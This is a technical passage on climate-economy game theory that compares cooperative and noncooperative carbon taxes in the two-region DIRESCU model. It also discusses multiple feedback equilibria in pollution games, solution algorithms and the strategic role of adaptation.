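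This fall depends on there being only one tipping event. If one collapse made others more likely, there would still be others to prevent. In the model with five interacting tipping points, the prospect of tipping and realistic attitudes to risk together raise the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 per ton of carbon dioxide.

DIRESCU also leaves out random shocks to economic growth. It is based on DSICE, a single-region model from Cai, Judd and Lontzek's *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015). In DSICE, growth shocks alone raise the social cost of carbon by 65%, to $61 per ton of carbon in 2005. With both growth shocks and tipping risk, the cost lies between the figures for each risk alone. Adding growth shocks to DIRESCU might therefore lower its taxes somewhat.

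### How much the assumptions matter

Cai and colleagues solved the model again with other preferences, and with parts of it disabled. All the taxes in this table include tipping risk. The last two columns give the equilibrium tax as a share of the planner's.

| | Planner, North | Planner, Tropic-South | Equilibrium, North | Equilibrium, Tropic-South | Share, North | Share, Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
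| Main case | 454 | 318 | 185 | 152 | 41% | 48% |
| More risk aversion (γ = 10) | 519 | 363 | 208 | 174 | 40% | 48% |
| Less willingness to shift consumption (ψ = 0.69) | 114 | 69 | 55 | 32 | 48% | 46% |
| Both changes | 132 | 80 | 63 | 38 | 48% | 48% |
| No sea level rise | 294 | 207 | 116 | 109 | 39% | 53% |
| No adaptation | 855 | 601 | 400 | 299 | 47% | 50% |

Across these assumptions, the planner's tax for the North ranges from 114 to 855 dollars, but the equilibrium tax stays between 39% and 53% of it. Most of the assumptions change how much a ton of carbon matters to both regions, so they raise or lower both taxes together. The ratio depends more on how the harm is divided between the regions.

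Willingness to shift consumption over time (ψ) greatly affects the tax because it changes the discount rate. In a growing economy, people in the future are richer than people today. If ψ is low, society is reluctant to give up consumption now for their benefit, so it discounts future harm heavily. Suppose that output and consumption per person both grow by 2% a year and population stays constant. A permanent loss of 1% of output is then worth about 0.4 years of today's output if ψ is 0.69 and about 1.2 years if ψ is 1.5. Without tipping risk, the planner's tax in the North rises by a similar factor, from 58 to 198 dollars.

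Published estimates of the social cost of carbon vary much less with ψ than DIRESCU's do. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds in a regression that estimates are 45 dollars per ton of carbon lower when 1/ψ is higher by one. This implies that raising ψ from 0.69 to 1.5 should add about 35 dollars, but in DIRESCU it adds 140. Anyone who quotes the model's 454 dollars should mention that the figure is 114 with DICE's value of ψ.

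Heat transport affects carbon taxes mainly through the risk of tipping. Without it, the North warms less in the model, so collapse is less likely, and the planner's initial taxes fall by about 13% in both regions. In the 2018 version, Cai and colleagues found that the cumulative probability of tipping reaches 1% in 2035 with heat transport and in 2044 without it. If there is no tipping risk, heat transport hardly affects the planner's initial taxes in the revised model. In the equilibrium, leaving out heat transport lowers the North's tax and slightly raises the Tropic-South's.

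### Comparing like with like

The difference between 454 and 185 dollars reflects capital transfers as well as climate cooperation. The planner sets carbon taxes and also moves capital between regions, while the equilibrium has no transfers.

Cai and colleagues prove in an appendix that self-interested regions would send each other nothing. They let each region choose an amount Δ, zero or more, to send to the other. Whatever a region sends, it can no longer consume or invest, and it also pays part of the cost of moving goods across the border. The loss in welfare per unit is at least u′(c), the value of a little more consumption, which is always positive. The region's own welfare gains nothing in return, so its best choice is Δ = 0. (The printed budget equations give the transfer the wrong sign, but correcting it does not change the conclusion.)

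The proof covers only gifts, not loans at interest or payments in exchange for emission cuts. It also assumes that the recipient's policy is fixed, when a richer neighbour could decide to tax carbon more.

The planner has a strong reason to make transfers to the Tropic-South, because a dollar adds more welfare there. Only the cost of moving goods limits these transfers. If a region's spending differs from its output by 10%, the region loses 0.5% of its output, and the loss quadruples when the difference doubles. The ratio of the planner's two taxes gives a rough idea of how much it transfers. A ratio of 454 to 318 implies that the Tropic-South spends about 43% more per dollar of its own output than the North does. If the North's economy is twice as large as the Tropic-South's, the North gives away about an eighth of its output, which is far more than any real aid budget.

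A fairer benchmark is a planner who sets carbon taxes for both regions but cannot move capital. This planner's initial taxes are 540 dollars in the North and 275 in the Tropic-South, and the equilibrium taxes are 34% and 55% of these. The gap is wider in the North than in the first comparison and narrower in the Tropic-South, where the equilibrium tax now exceeds half of the cooperative one. Without tipping risk, the planner's taxes are 236 and 118 dollars, and the equilibrium taxes are 38% and 57% of these.

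Transfers change the two regions' taxes more through the value of capital than through the size of the economies. Without transfers, the North stays richer and the Tropic-South poorer, so an extra dollar is worth about twice as much in the Tropic-South, and the planner's tax in the North is about twice that in the Tropic-South. Cai and colleagues attribute the change to size, because transfers leave the North with less capital, less output and so less damage, which lowers its tax, and do the reverse in the Tropic-South. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the planner counts the same worldwide harm in both regions' taxes.

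A planner who cannot send money to the poorer South can still help it by making the North do more of the emission cutting, so even the comparison without transfers mixes climate policy with redistribution. The 2018 version of the model offers a way to separate the two. Cai and colleagues also solved it with Negishi weights, which favor the richer region's welfare just enough that moving a dollar between regions brings no gain. They call this case "competition", but it is still a planner's solution because a single decision-maker counts the harm to both regions.

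| Planner, with tipping risk | North | Tropic-South | Equilibrium share, North | Equilibrium share, Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, transfers | 454 | 318 | 41% | 48% |
| Equal weights, no transfers | 540 | 275 | 34% | 55% |
| Negishi weights (2018 version) | 378 | 384 | 49% | 40% |

Under Negishi weights the two taxes are practically equal, and the small difference is an approximation error. The Tropic-South is now the region that falls further short of cooperation. So cooperation would raise carbon taxes under all three planners, but which region should raise its tax more depends on the welfare weights. The 2018 planner with equal weights sets taxes of 446 and 316 dollars, so the two versions of the model are close enough to compare.

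The Negishi case also helps separate the two causes of low taxes. A planner with no reason to redistribute sets a tax roughly equal to the sum of both regions' harm in dollars. If the regions differed from the planner only in ignoring each other's harm, their equilibrium taxes would add up to about the planner's tax. Without tipping risk, they add up to 157 dollars, against 163 for the planner. With tipping risk, they add up to 337 dollars, against about 380. Ignored harm therefore explains nearly all of the gap without tipping risk and most of it with the risk. The remainder includes the strategic effect, but also differences between the two versions and between their climate paths.

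The theory would predict a small strategic effect here. The effect depends on each additional ton of carbon doing more harm than the last. In DIRESCU, as in climate science, each additional ton traps a little less heat than the last, which offsets much of the rise in damage per degree.

### What two blocs leave out

DIRESCU has only two players, the regions north and south of 30° north, and assumes full cooperation within each. The dividing line runs through the United States, China and India, so neither region corresponds to any real decision-maker or alliance. The Northern tax of 185 dollars includes the harm to every country in the North, which is more than any actual government takes into account.

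The two equilibrium taxes sum to about 337 dollars per ton of carbon. If that is roughly the worldwide harm from a ton, a country that bears 5% of the harm would set a tax of about 17 dollars on its own, or less than 5 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. A cold country that expects to gain from moderate warming might set no tax. The equilibrium taxes in DIRESCU are therefore better read as what two large, disciplined coalitions would do than as a forecast of policy without cooperation.

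More players make the feedback equilibrium much harder to compute, since each region adds at least one capital stock to the state variables. *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (2023) divides the world into more regions but uses an open-loop equilibrium. Even a single country may be too large a unit, and *The social cost of carbon in regions and industries from ESG perspective* (Tian, Tian and Zhao, 2026) applies cooperative and noncooperative games to eight economic regions within China.

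*Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) has the most players, with 57 countries and regions. When each acts in its own interest and takes the others' behaviour as given, the world warms by about 3.0°C by 2100. With cooperation, it warms by about 1.8°C. In DIRESCU, the temperature difference between the two solutions is far smaller over this century. Part of the contrast comes from the larger number of players, but Gazzotti and colleagues also assume much more severe damage from warming, so we cannot tell from the two models how much each factor contributes.

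## Is there only one feedback equilibrium, and how is it found?

A game can have more than one feedback equilibrium. In the two-country game, the linear rule with its steady-state tax of 46.9 is one of infinitely many equilibria, and some of the others have taxes much closer to the planner's 66.7. DIRESCU may also have several equilibria, because the algorithm used to compute its taxes finds one without showing that it is the only one. The reported gap between cooperative and noncooperative taxes therefore depends partly on which equilibrium a modeller computes.

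### Nonlinear rules in the two-country game

The linear solution started from a guess that the value function is quadratic, which makes the tax a straight-line function of the stock. Dockner and Long also solved the game without this guess, assuming only that both countries follow the same smooth rule. They used a method that Tsutsui and Mino developed in 1990 for two competing firms.

Let τ(P) be the tax when the stock is P. As before, V′(P) = −τ(P) and each country emits A − τ(P). Substituting both into the Bellman equation and differentiating with respect to P gives

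τ′(P) = [(r + k)τ − sP] / [2A − kP − 3τ].

(Dockner and Long write the equation in terms of emissions, which comes to the same thing.)

This differential equation gives the slope of the rule at any combination of stock and tax. To find the whole rule, you also need to know the tax at one particular stock, which the game does not determine. Each choice of that tax leads to a different rule. The straight line is one of them, and the rest are curves.

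The equation also shows how a curved rule can lead to higher taxes. In steady state the two countries emit exactly what nature removes, so 2(A − τ) = kP. The denominator then equals −τ, and rearranging gives

τ = sP / (r + k + τ′).

This is the steady-state formula from the linear case, with the slope τ′ in place of a. The slope is positive under the linear rule but negative on some of the curves. There, the neighbour taxes less and emits more when the stock rises, so a change in one country's emissions moves the other's in the same direction. This reverses the sign of the strategic effect. Each country has more reason to restrain its emissions than it would against a fixed schedule, and its tax exceeds the open-loop tax for the same stock.

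There is a limit to how negative the slope can be. If the stock rises by one unit, nature removes k more units a year. If each country responds by emitting more than k/2 extra, the two of them add more than nature takes away, and the stock drifts off instead of returning to its steady state. So τ′ must stay above −k/2. Combined with the steady-state condition, this gives a lower bound on the stock:

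P > 2A(2r + k) / [k(2r + k) + 4s].

In the earlier example, the lower bound on the stock is 1,714, where the tax would be 57.1. The upper end of the range is 4,000, the stock with no policy. Dockner and Long show that every stock between these two can be a stable steady state of some equilibrium. Some equilibria therefore lead to much worse outcomes than the linear rule's stock of 2,124, and others lead to better ones.

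The lower bound is also the steady state a planner would choose at a discount rate of 2r instead of r. Doubling a low discount rate makes little difference, so the lower bound approaches the planner's stock as r approaches zero. The table shows steady-state stocks for three discount rates, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Discount rate | Planner | Lower bound for nonlinear rules | Open-loop equilibrium | Linear rule |
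|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,333 | 1,714 | 2,000 | 2,124 |
| 1% | 923 | 1,037 | 1,500 | 1,726 |
| 0.1% | 813 | 825 | 1,351 | 1,613 |

On the curve that leads to a stock of 1,800 at the 5% discount rate, the tax is about 72 when the stock is 4,000. It falls to 52.6 as the stock declines to about 2,100, then rises to 55.0 as the stock declines further to 1,800. Near the steady state, each country's tax is about 1.8 lower when the stock is 100 units higher.

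Suppose the two countries have settled at the linear rule's steady-state stock of 2,124 and both switch to this curve. Each country's tax immediately rises from 46.9 to 52.6, and its welfare improves from about −34,800 to −28,500. A planner taking over at the same stock would achieve −19,100, so the switch yields about 40% of the gain from full cooperation. No treaty has to enforce the new rule, because neither country gains by leaving it while the other follows it.

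Dockner and Long are careful not to conclude that governments can manage the climate without cooperating. Both countries would have to pick the same rule from an uncountable set, and the game provides no basis for choosing one. The model also assumes identical countries, full information and no shocks. The rule would also be hard to explain to voters, because at some pollution levels it requires a government to lower its carbon tax as pollution gets worse.

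### Where the better rules stop working

The curve that leads to 1,800 does so only from stocks above about 1,624. That level is also a steady state, but an unstable one, and from any lower stock the same rule drives pollution down instead of up to 1,800. Rules with better (lower) steady states reach them from a smaller range of starting stocks. A curve leading to 2,000 works from any stock above about 1,365, while the stock can approach the lower bound of 1,714 only from above.

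None of the curves that improve on the linear rule leads to its steady state from a stock below about 1,076. In this example, the linear rule is the only smooth rule that works from a clean atmosphere, because every other curve either reaches a stock where its slope becomes infinite and the rule breaks off, or lets pollution grow without limit.

In a related result from 2002, Rubio and Casino showed that Dockner and Long's result fails when the stock starts below the planner's steady state, as Kossioris, Plexousakis and colleagues (2008) recount in *Feedback Nash equilibria for non-linear differential games in pollution control*. This is a problem for climate policy because the world modelled in DIRESCU looks more like the case with low starting stocks, where the better rules are of no use. Even the planner's first-year taxes in DIRESCU prevent less than half of industrial emissions, so the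 planner lets atmospheric carbon keep rising for a while.

A rule that jumps at certain stocks may cover starting points that smooth rules cannot. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw report that Jaakkola and Wagener derived such rules for the quadratic pollution game in 2023. They also cite a 2007 result by Wirl that nonlinear rules can ease the problem only if the elasticity of marginal utility increases with emissions. The quadratic benefit function meets this condition. With A = 100, emitting 1% more lowers the marginal benefit by 0.25% when emissions are 20 and by 4% when they are 80. With a logarithmic benefit function, the drop is 1% at every emissions level.

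### When pollution feeds on itself

In the two-country game, nature removes a constant share of the stock. Real systems can also add to their own pollution. Warming permafrost releases carbon, and the mud at the bottom of a lake releases phosphorus that has washed in from farms over many years. Kossioris and colleagues studied a lake shared by n farming communities, in which the phosphorus level x changes according to

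dx/dt = a₁ + … + aₙ − bx + x² / (x² + 1).

Community i adds aᵢ and has a payoff of ln aᵢ − cx². The last term of the equation for x is the release from the mud, which rises steeply at intermediate levels of x. Because of this release, the same inflow can sustain either a clear or a murky lake.

Again, the Bellman equation leads to a differential equation for the rule, but the game does not specify a starting point for solving it. Kossioris and colleagues therefore solved the equation numerically from each possible steady state and kept the stable equilibrium with the highest welfare.

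With two communities and a 3% discount rate, the planner's steady state is 0.353 and the best feedback equilibrium's is 0.380. The open-loop equilibrium leads to 0.393 or, from a dirty start, to 1.58. These two-community results agree with Dockner and Long. With three communities, however, the best feedback steady state is 0.417, slightly worse than the better open-loop steady state of 0.412.

The steady states were a poor guide to welfare. When Kossioris and colleagues added up the discounted payoffs along the whole path, the best feedback equilibrium generally did worse than the open-loop equilibrium, even with two communities, though the difference was small for starting levels between 0.19 and 0.46. They also found that, from some clean starting points, communities that reconsidered after a few years would prefer a different equilibrium from the one they first chose, so agreeing once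 on the best equilibrium isn't enough.

Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw found a more hopeful result for a similar lake, using a rule that is defined at every phosphorus level and jumps at some of them. With two users, phosphorus settles at 0.88 in their units in the feedback equilibrium and at 0.85 under the planner. The next table shows each user's welfare at the best and worst starting levels.

| | Best starting level | Worst starting level |
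|---|---|---|
| Planner | −43 | −67 |
| Feedback equilibrium | −44 | −71 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −43 | −86 |

The feedback equilibrium's advantage over the open-loop one arises when the lake starts out dirty. The lake can stay murky permanently under fixed schedules, while feedback rules return it to the clear state. Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw suggest that users who follow the feedback rules could get close to the cooperative outcome without regulation.

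I would not extend that conclusion to carbon taxes, because the lake has two or three identical users and each bears a large share of the harm that user causes. But the comparison with Kossioris and colleagues shows that the ranking of feedback and open-loop outcomes depends on which rules the modeller allows.

### Working backward from a final year

Dockner and Long attribute the multiplicity to the infinite horizon, which restricts behavior in the distant future too loosely to single out one rule. A fixed end date adds the missing restriction. If nothing counts after that date in the two-country game, the final tax is zero at every stock. Solving backward from there gives a tax that is linear in the stock at every earlier date, and 21 years before the end its slope is already within 1% of the infinite-horizon linear rule's slope of 0.0132.

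The modeller gets the linear rule only because of the value they assign to the final year. If they instead used the value function of the curve that leads to 1,800, they would get that curve at every earlier date.

Cai and colleagues solve DIRESCU backward from 2315. To value each possible state in that year, they assume that from then on industrial emissions are zero, adaptation rates and the shares of output consumed and invested stay constant, and no tipping event occurs. Each region's terminal value is its discounted utility over the following 300 years.

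The algorithm then moves to 2314 and chooses a large set of sample states. At each of them it looks for the six controls, three per region, that meet these conditions in both regions:

- One more dollar of consumption now is worth as much as the discounted value of one more dollar of capital next year.
- One more dollar spent on adaptation saves exactly one dollar of output.
- Preventing one more ton of emissions costs as much as the region loses from one more ton of carbon in next year's atmosphere.

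The computer solves all six conditions together. Each region takes the other's action this year as given, and the strategic effect enters through next year's value functions.

An exact solution is sometimes hard to find, especially at the edge of the sampled range or where a control hits its limit. Cai and colleagues therefore allow small errors in the conditions, up to a cap, and minimize the total error.

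The solution gives each region's welfare at every sample state, but the next step back also requires welfare at the states in between. The algorithm therefore fits polynomials through the sampled values, with a separate polynomial for each region before and after tipping. Leaving out high-order combinations of variables keeps the polynomials manageable. A polynomial in ten variables has 1,001 coefficients if the powers in each term add up to at most four, but almost ten million if each variable's power can separately be as high as four.

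After computing the 2314 value functions, the algorithm repeats the procedure for 2313 and each earlier year back to 2015. The sample states within a year do not depend on one another, so many processors can work on them at once.

### How far the tests go

Cai and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simple game of Engwerda's that has three feedback equilibria, and it converged to one of them. They also applied it to Rui and Miranda's model of international commodity markets and got results close to the published ones. For both tests they adapted the method to an infinite horizon by repeating the backward step until the value functions stopped changing.

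In the first test, the algorithm found a genuine equilibrium, but its output did not show that there were two others. Cai and colleagues think that DIRESCU may have a unique equilibrium in each case they study, "although we cannot prove it in theory". They do not prove that an equilibrium exists either, and say only that the method can find one if there is one.

The fixed final year makes a whole family of equilibria like Dockner and Long's less likely, but it does not guarantee uniqueness. If the six conditions had two solutions at some state in some year, the two would lead to different value functions for all earlier years. Cai warns in the later review that such conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and advises modellers always to check whether their solution is unique. One practical check is to rerun the algorithm from different initial guesses, which can reveal a second equilibrium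 but cannot prove that there is only one.

Changing the terminal values did not significantly change DIRESCU's results, unsurprisingly, because at a discount factor of 0.985 welfare in 2315 has only about 1% of the weight of welfare in 2015. The test suggests that errors about the distant future have little effect on the tax figures. It is weaker evidence on whether other equilibria exist, because with no industrial emissions after 2315, the regions have no later emission choices through which to reward or punish each other.

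### Other ways to compute an equilibrium

In continuous time, as in the two-country game, the Bellman equations are called Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations. A modeller can solve them either by replacing derivatives with differences between neighbouring points on a grid or by fitting flexible functions that satisfy the equations at selected points. Both methods work well when the value functions are smooth and there is only one equilibrium. When the rules jump, the equations can have several solutions, and some of them are not equilibria.

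Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw designed their method for that harder case. It starts with guesses for the rule and the value function on a grid of 601 phosphorus levels. At each level it finds the amount of phosphorus a user would add if the current value function were correct. When there are two candidates, it picks the one that better fits the slope of the value function. It then simulates the lake forward from every level under the new rule, adds up the discounted payoffs, and moves the value function halfway toward the result. It repeats these steps until neither the rule nor the value function changes.

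The forward simulation ties the value function to what would actually happen under the rule, which the equations alone do not do when there are jumps. The method still depends on a good first guess and may not find the equilibrium with the highest welfare. The paper leaves finding all the equilibria to future research. The method also relies on a full grid, which needed 40,401 points in a version with two state variables, and DIRESCU has ten continuous state variables.

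Neural networks can replace the grid. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026) describes Deep Equilibrium Nets, in which a network takes the state of the economy as input and returns the decisions. Training adjusts the network to reduce how far those decisions violate the model's equilibrium conditions, so it doesn't require correct answers in advance. Adding a state variable adds one input to the network instead of multiplying the number of grid points.

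Scheidegger applies the method to a version of DICE with a single planner. The basic model has eight conditions, and separating attitudes to risk and time adds an output and a ninth condition. A game between regions would need a set of conditions for each region, including how each responds to the other's rule. Cai names deep learning among the tools that future climate-economy models should use.

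Each of Dockner and Long's curves satisfies the equilibrium conditions exactly over its own range of stocks. A network trained on those conditions could converge to any of them with near-zero error, depending on its initial settings and the states it trains on. More computing power therefore would not determine whether the equilibrium is unique.

### What multiplicity does to the tax gap

In the two-country example, the steady-state tax under the linear rule is 19.8 below the planner's. The gap is about 9.5 under the best nonlinear rules and close to 66.7 under the worst, which means almost no tax. At a discount rate of 1%, the gap is 20.1 under the linear rule and only 2.8 under the best nonlinear rules. A modeller who reports a single figure has therefore chosen one of these equilibria, either deliberately or through the choice of algorithm.

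The linear rule is a good choice in this game because it works from every starting stock, it is the limit of finite-horizon solutions as the final date moves further away, and it doesn't require governments to coordinate on one curve among infinitely many. In a model too complicated for linear rules, the natural counterpart is to solve backward from a final year, as Cai and colleagues do. Their finding that noncooperative taxes start at less than half the planner's is therefore a reasonable central case, but it describes the equilibrium they computed, and the model might have others.

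This doubt remains even though the strategic effect in DIRESCU appears small. If every unit of pollution in the two-country game did the same harm, d, the linear rule would have no strategic effect and its tax would be d/(r + k). Curved rules would still exist, and the best of them would support steady-state taxes approaching d/(r + k/2). With r and k both at 5%, that limit is two thirds of the planner's tax, while the linear rule's tax is half of it.

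## What happens to adaptation when regions do not cooperate?

Regions that act alone adapt more than they would under a cooperative planner, because their low carbon taxes lead to a warmer world. A sea wall around Jakarta protects only Jakarta, so the city that pays for it gets the whole benefit and has no reason to build too little. Self-interest therefore distorts adaptation only indirectly, through its effect on the climate. Adaptation works this way in DIRESCU, where regions pay for protection one year at a time. When protection lasts for decades, a region that builds it also induces its neighbours to cut emissions, and adaptation can then make free-riding worse.

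### The condition for the adaptation rate

Let G be a region's output before any damage, D the damage from warming and sea level rise as a share of output, J the share lost to the tipping event, and z the adaptation rate. In DIRESCU, output after damage is

Y = (1 − J)G / (1 + (1 − z)D).

Adaptation that avoids a share z of the damage costs 0.115z^3.6 of this output, a formula that Cai and colleagues took from AD-DICE, a version of DICE with adaptation. The cost rises steeply with the share avoided, from 0.003% of output for a tenth of the damage to about 0.9% for half and 11.5% for all of it.

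If the region also spends a share m of output on emission cuts, it keeps

(1 − m − 0.115z^3.6)Y.

A higher z raises Y but also raises the cost of protection. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives

(1 − m − 0.115z^3.6) × D / (1 + (1 − z)D) = 0.414z^2.6.

The left side is the share of output that a little more protection saves, and the right side is the cost of that protection (0.414 = 0.115 × 3.6). G and J drop out, so neither the size of the economy nor the loss from a past tipping event affects the rate.

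If unprotected damage would be 5% of output and mitigation costs are ignored, the condition gives an adaptation rate of about 0.44. The region spends 0.6% of its output on protection and still suffers damage of about 2.8%. If unprotected damage would be 8%, the rate is about 0.52, protection costs 1.1% of output, and the remaining damage is 3.8%. Doubling the unprotected damage raises the rate by only about 30%, because each further step of protection costs more than the last. Full protection would be worthwhile only if unprotected damage reached about 47% of output.

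The planner's adaptation rates satisfy the same condition. It does not include the other region's welfare or the future value of a cleaner atmosphere, because protection in one region changes neither damage in the other nor this year's emissions. Industrial emissions in DIRESCU depend on output before damage. The planner and the region therefore both choose adaptation rates to maximize the region's output after damage and costs.

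In the same state, the two adaptation rates can differ only because the planner spends more on emission cuts, which leaves slightly less output to protect. Even if the North prevented all its industrial emissions in the first year, at a cost of about 6% of output, its adaptation rate would be only about 2% lower.

### More adaptation in a warmer world

Cai and colleagues' simulations showed higher adaptation rates in both regions under the feedback equilibrium than under the planner. Lower carbon taxes in the equilibrium lead to more warming, which makes protection more valuable.

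The difference in adaptation is probably small this century, because the North's average warming is only about 7% higher in the equilibrium than under the planner. If damage grows with the square of warming, damage is about 14% higher, which raises the adaptation rate by about 5%, for example from 0.44 to 0.46.

Tipping risk instead lowers adaptation rates, because it leads to higher taxes that keep the world cooler. Leaving heat transport out of the model makes the planner's adaptation rates too low in the North and too high in the Tropic-South.

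The Tropic-South adapts more than the North, although it warms less and has the lower carbon tax. The adaptation condition depends on damage as a share of output, which is larger in the Tropic-South, whereas a carbon tax is based on harm in dollars.

This ranking depends on the assumption that protection costs the same share of output in both regions. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that air conditioning sharply reduced deaths from heat in the United States, while extreme heat still does great harm in rural India, where few people have it. They infer that adaptation may come more slowly in the Tropic-South. DIRESCU's high adaptation rates for that region indicate how much protection would be worth buying, which may be more than poor countries can finance.

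In *Games with Adaptation and Mitigation*, Hritonenko, Hritonenko and Yatsenko (2020) studied a static game in which each of n identical countries chooses how much to pollute and how much to spend on emission cuts and on adaptation. A country adapts only if adaptation is effective enough, and the threshold is higher for less productive economies, so the poorest countries do not adapt at all.

Cooperation also raises the threshold, because cooperating countries pollute less and have less to protect themselves from. In the version without spending on emission cuts, the cooperative threshold is n^((2 + η)/(1 + η)) times the competitive one, where η measures risk aversion. With two countries and η at 0.875, a value the paper cites from data on many countries, adaptation has to be about 2.9 times as effective for cooperating countries to start using it as for competing ones. Once they do, they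 spend less on it than competing countries would.

Yatsenko and Hritonenko (2016), in *To Mitigate or to Adapt to Climate Change*, found the same pattern in a dynamic game with an open-loop equilibrium, where countries that do not cooperate produce, consume, pollute and adapt too much. In DIRESCU, "too much" adaptation means more than in the cooperative world, but the regions spend the right amount given how warm the equilibrium world is.

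### Adaptation and the carbon tax

The option to adapt roughly halves DIRESCU's initial carbon taxes, which the table gives in dollars per ton of carbon. The last two columns show the equilibrium tax as a share of the planner's.

| | Planner, North | Planner, Tropic-South | Equilibrium, North | Equilibrium, Tropic-South | Share, North | Share, Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping risk, with adaptation | 454 | 318 | 185 | 152 | 41% | 48% |
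| Tipping risk, no adaptation | 855 | 601 | 400 | 299 | 47% | 50% |
| No tipping risk, with adaptation | 198 | 137 | 90 | 67 | 45% | 49% |
| No tipping risk, no adaptation | 553 | 384 | 355 | 214 | 64% | 56% |

A region with an adaptation rate of 0.44 bears about 56% of the harm that extra warming would otherwise do, so an extra ton of carbon harms it less. Adaptation lowers the taxes proportionally more when there is no tipping risk, because it protects against heat and rising seas but not against the loss from a collapse of the Atlantic currents.

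Adaptation narrows the gap in dollars between the planner's taxes and the regions' own, but widens it in relative terms. The relative gap widens most in the North without tipping risk, where the equilibrium tax falls from 64% of the planner's to 45%. A likely reason is that regions acting in their own interest normally raise their taxes as the climate gets worse, and adaptation weakens this response because a region protects itself more as damage grows. When damage before protection rises from 5% to 8% of output, an increase of 60%, the damage remaining after protection rises by only 36%.

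### Protection that lasts

In DIRESCU, protection lasts one year and is not a state variable, so the other region's policy rule cannot respond to it. A region therefore gains nothing by buying more protection than it needs. Sea walls, drainage systems and reservoirs last much longer. *The strategic impact of adaptation in a transboundary pollution dynamic game* (Vardar and Zaccour, 2017) treats protection as capital that each region builds up over time, which lets neighbours see it and respond.

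Their model is the pollution game of Dockner and Long with a fixed horizon of 20 years. Region i's yearly damage is

½sP² − γAᵢP,

where P is the pollution stock, Aᵢ is the region's adaptation capital and γ is how well that capital works. One more unit of pollution costs the region sP − γAᵢ a year, so a better-protected region has less reason to limit its emissions. The capital wears out at 10% a year, and the cost of investment grows with the square of the amount invested.

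Vardar and Zaccour solved for the feedback equilibrium numerically. They varied each parameter by up to 25% in both directions, and the directions of the following responses never changed:

- A region with more adaptation capital emits more.
- Its neighbour expects this, so it emits less and invests more in its own protection.
- More pollution leads both regions to emit less and invest more.

At the start of the game, the neighbour cuts its emissions by only about a tenth as much as the adapting region increases its own, so total emissions rise. Pollution is highest when both regions can adapt and lowest when neither can.

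If only one region can adapt, it emits more than in any other case and suffers the least damage. The region that cannot adapt emits less than it would if neither could, but suffers more damage because the air is more polluted. It is worse off than if adaptation did not exist, while its neighbour is better off. A country might be unable to adapt because it lacks the money or no protection exists against the kind of damage it faces.

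Adaptation has this influence because of its timing. Vardar and Zaccour cite a 2009 result by Zehaie that self-protection has a strategic effect on the other region when regions choose it before they choose their emission cuts. A finished sea wall, unlike a plan to build one, makes it credible that a region will emit more.

### A race to protect

In the two-country example with A = 100, r = k = 0.05 and s = 0.0025, lasting protection can leave both countries worse off. Suppose the countries have settled at the linear feedback equilibrium, where the pollution stock is 2,124. Each can now buy permanent protection that lowers its yearly damage by 1 for every unit of pollution in the air. One more unit of pollution then adds 4.3 a year to a protected country's damage instead of 5.3.

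The tax rule is still bᵢ + aP, and its slope a is still 0.0132. The constants now solve

(r + k + a)bᵢ = a(2A − b₁ − b₂) − gᵢ,

where gᵢ is 1 for a protected country and 0 for an unprotected one. If only country 1 buys protection, its tax falls by 8.0 at any given stock, and country 2's tax rises by 0.8. The next table shows the new steady states. Welfare is the discounted total from the moment of purchase, after paying 40,000 for the protection.

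| | Neither protects | Only country 1 protects | Both protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, country 1 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 42.2 |
| Tax, country 2 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 42.2 |
| Emissions, country 1 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 57.8 |
| Emissions, country 2 | 53.1 | 51.0 | 57.8 |
| Stock | 2,124 | 2,218 | 2,311 |
| Welfare, country 1 | −34,800 | −31,000 | −37,500 |
| Welfare, country 2 | −34,800 | −42,400 | −37,500 |

Each country is better off buying protection whatever the other does. Buying it raises country 1's welfare from −34,800 to −31,000 if country 2 stays unprotected, and from −42,400 to −37,500 if country 2 also buys it. Both countries therefore buy protection, and both end up worse off than if neither had. This prisoner's dilemma adds to the one over emissions.

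The dilemma arises only when the price of protection is between about 37,300 and 43,800. Above that range, neither country would be the first to buy protection, and below it, both gain when both buy. A planner would not buy protection at 40,000, because at the planner's cleaner steady state, protecting one country is worth only about 27,600 to the two countries together.

### Preparing for a tipping event

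Regions can also build protection against a disaster that has not happened yet. Elgersma (2024), in *Mitigation, Adaptation and Cooperation in Response to Climate Disaster*, added a tipping event to a two-country pollution game and compared a planner with a feedback equilibrium. The chance of the event per year is approximately

0.008P² + 0.008,

so emission cuts can reduce the first term but not the second. After the event, each country loses 1/(1 + K) a year, where K is the adaptation capital it built beforehand. One unit of capital halves the loss.

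Elgersma solved both versions with and without the option to build this capital. The option hardly changes the planner's long-run pollution, but it raises pollution considerably in the equilibrium. The increase is larger when the disaster is more severe or when its probability depends more strongly on pollution. Adaptation therefore makes cooperation more valuable. Elgersma notes that Vardar and Zaccour's mechanism still operates in this richer model, which has uncertainty and an infinite horizon.

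The planner's indifference to adaptation may be largely due to the model's parameter values. Elgersma's formulas imply that, after the event, pollution settles at about 0.12 under the planner and about 1.45 in the equilibrium. It is even lower before the event. With so little pollution, the planner faces a yearly risk of about 0.8%, and emission cuts could remove almost none of it, so there is little room for adaptation to relax emission policy. In DIRESCU, where the planner still allows substantial emissions, adaptation cuts the planner's tax by about 47%.

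The two models' results are more consistent on how the equilibrium compares with the planner's solution. In DIRESCU with tipping risk, adaptation lowers the North's tax by 54% in the equilibrium and by 47% under the planner. The difference might be larger if regions could also prepare for the collapse, which accounts for more than half of their initial taxes.

### When protection affects other regions

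All the models so far assume that protection benefits only the region that buys it, but some protection also benefits other regions. *Global warming as an asymmetric public bad* (Giraudet and Guivarch, 2017) cites an example from the economist Robert Mendelsohn, in which countries that draw on the same aquifer may have to manage it jointly. Research into drought-resistant crops can also help farmers in countries that paid nothing for it. A region acting alone would ignore the benefits to others and spend too little on such protection, just as it does on emission cuts.

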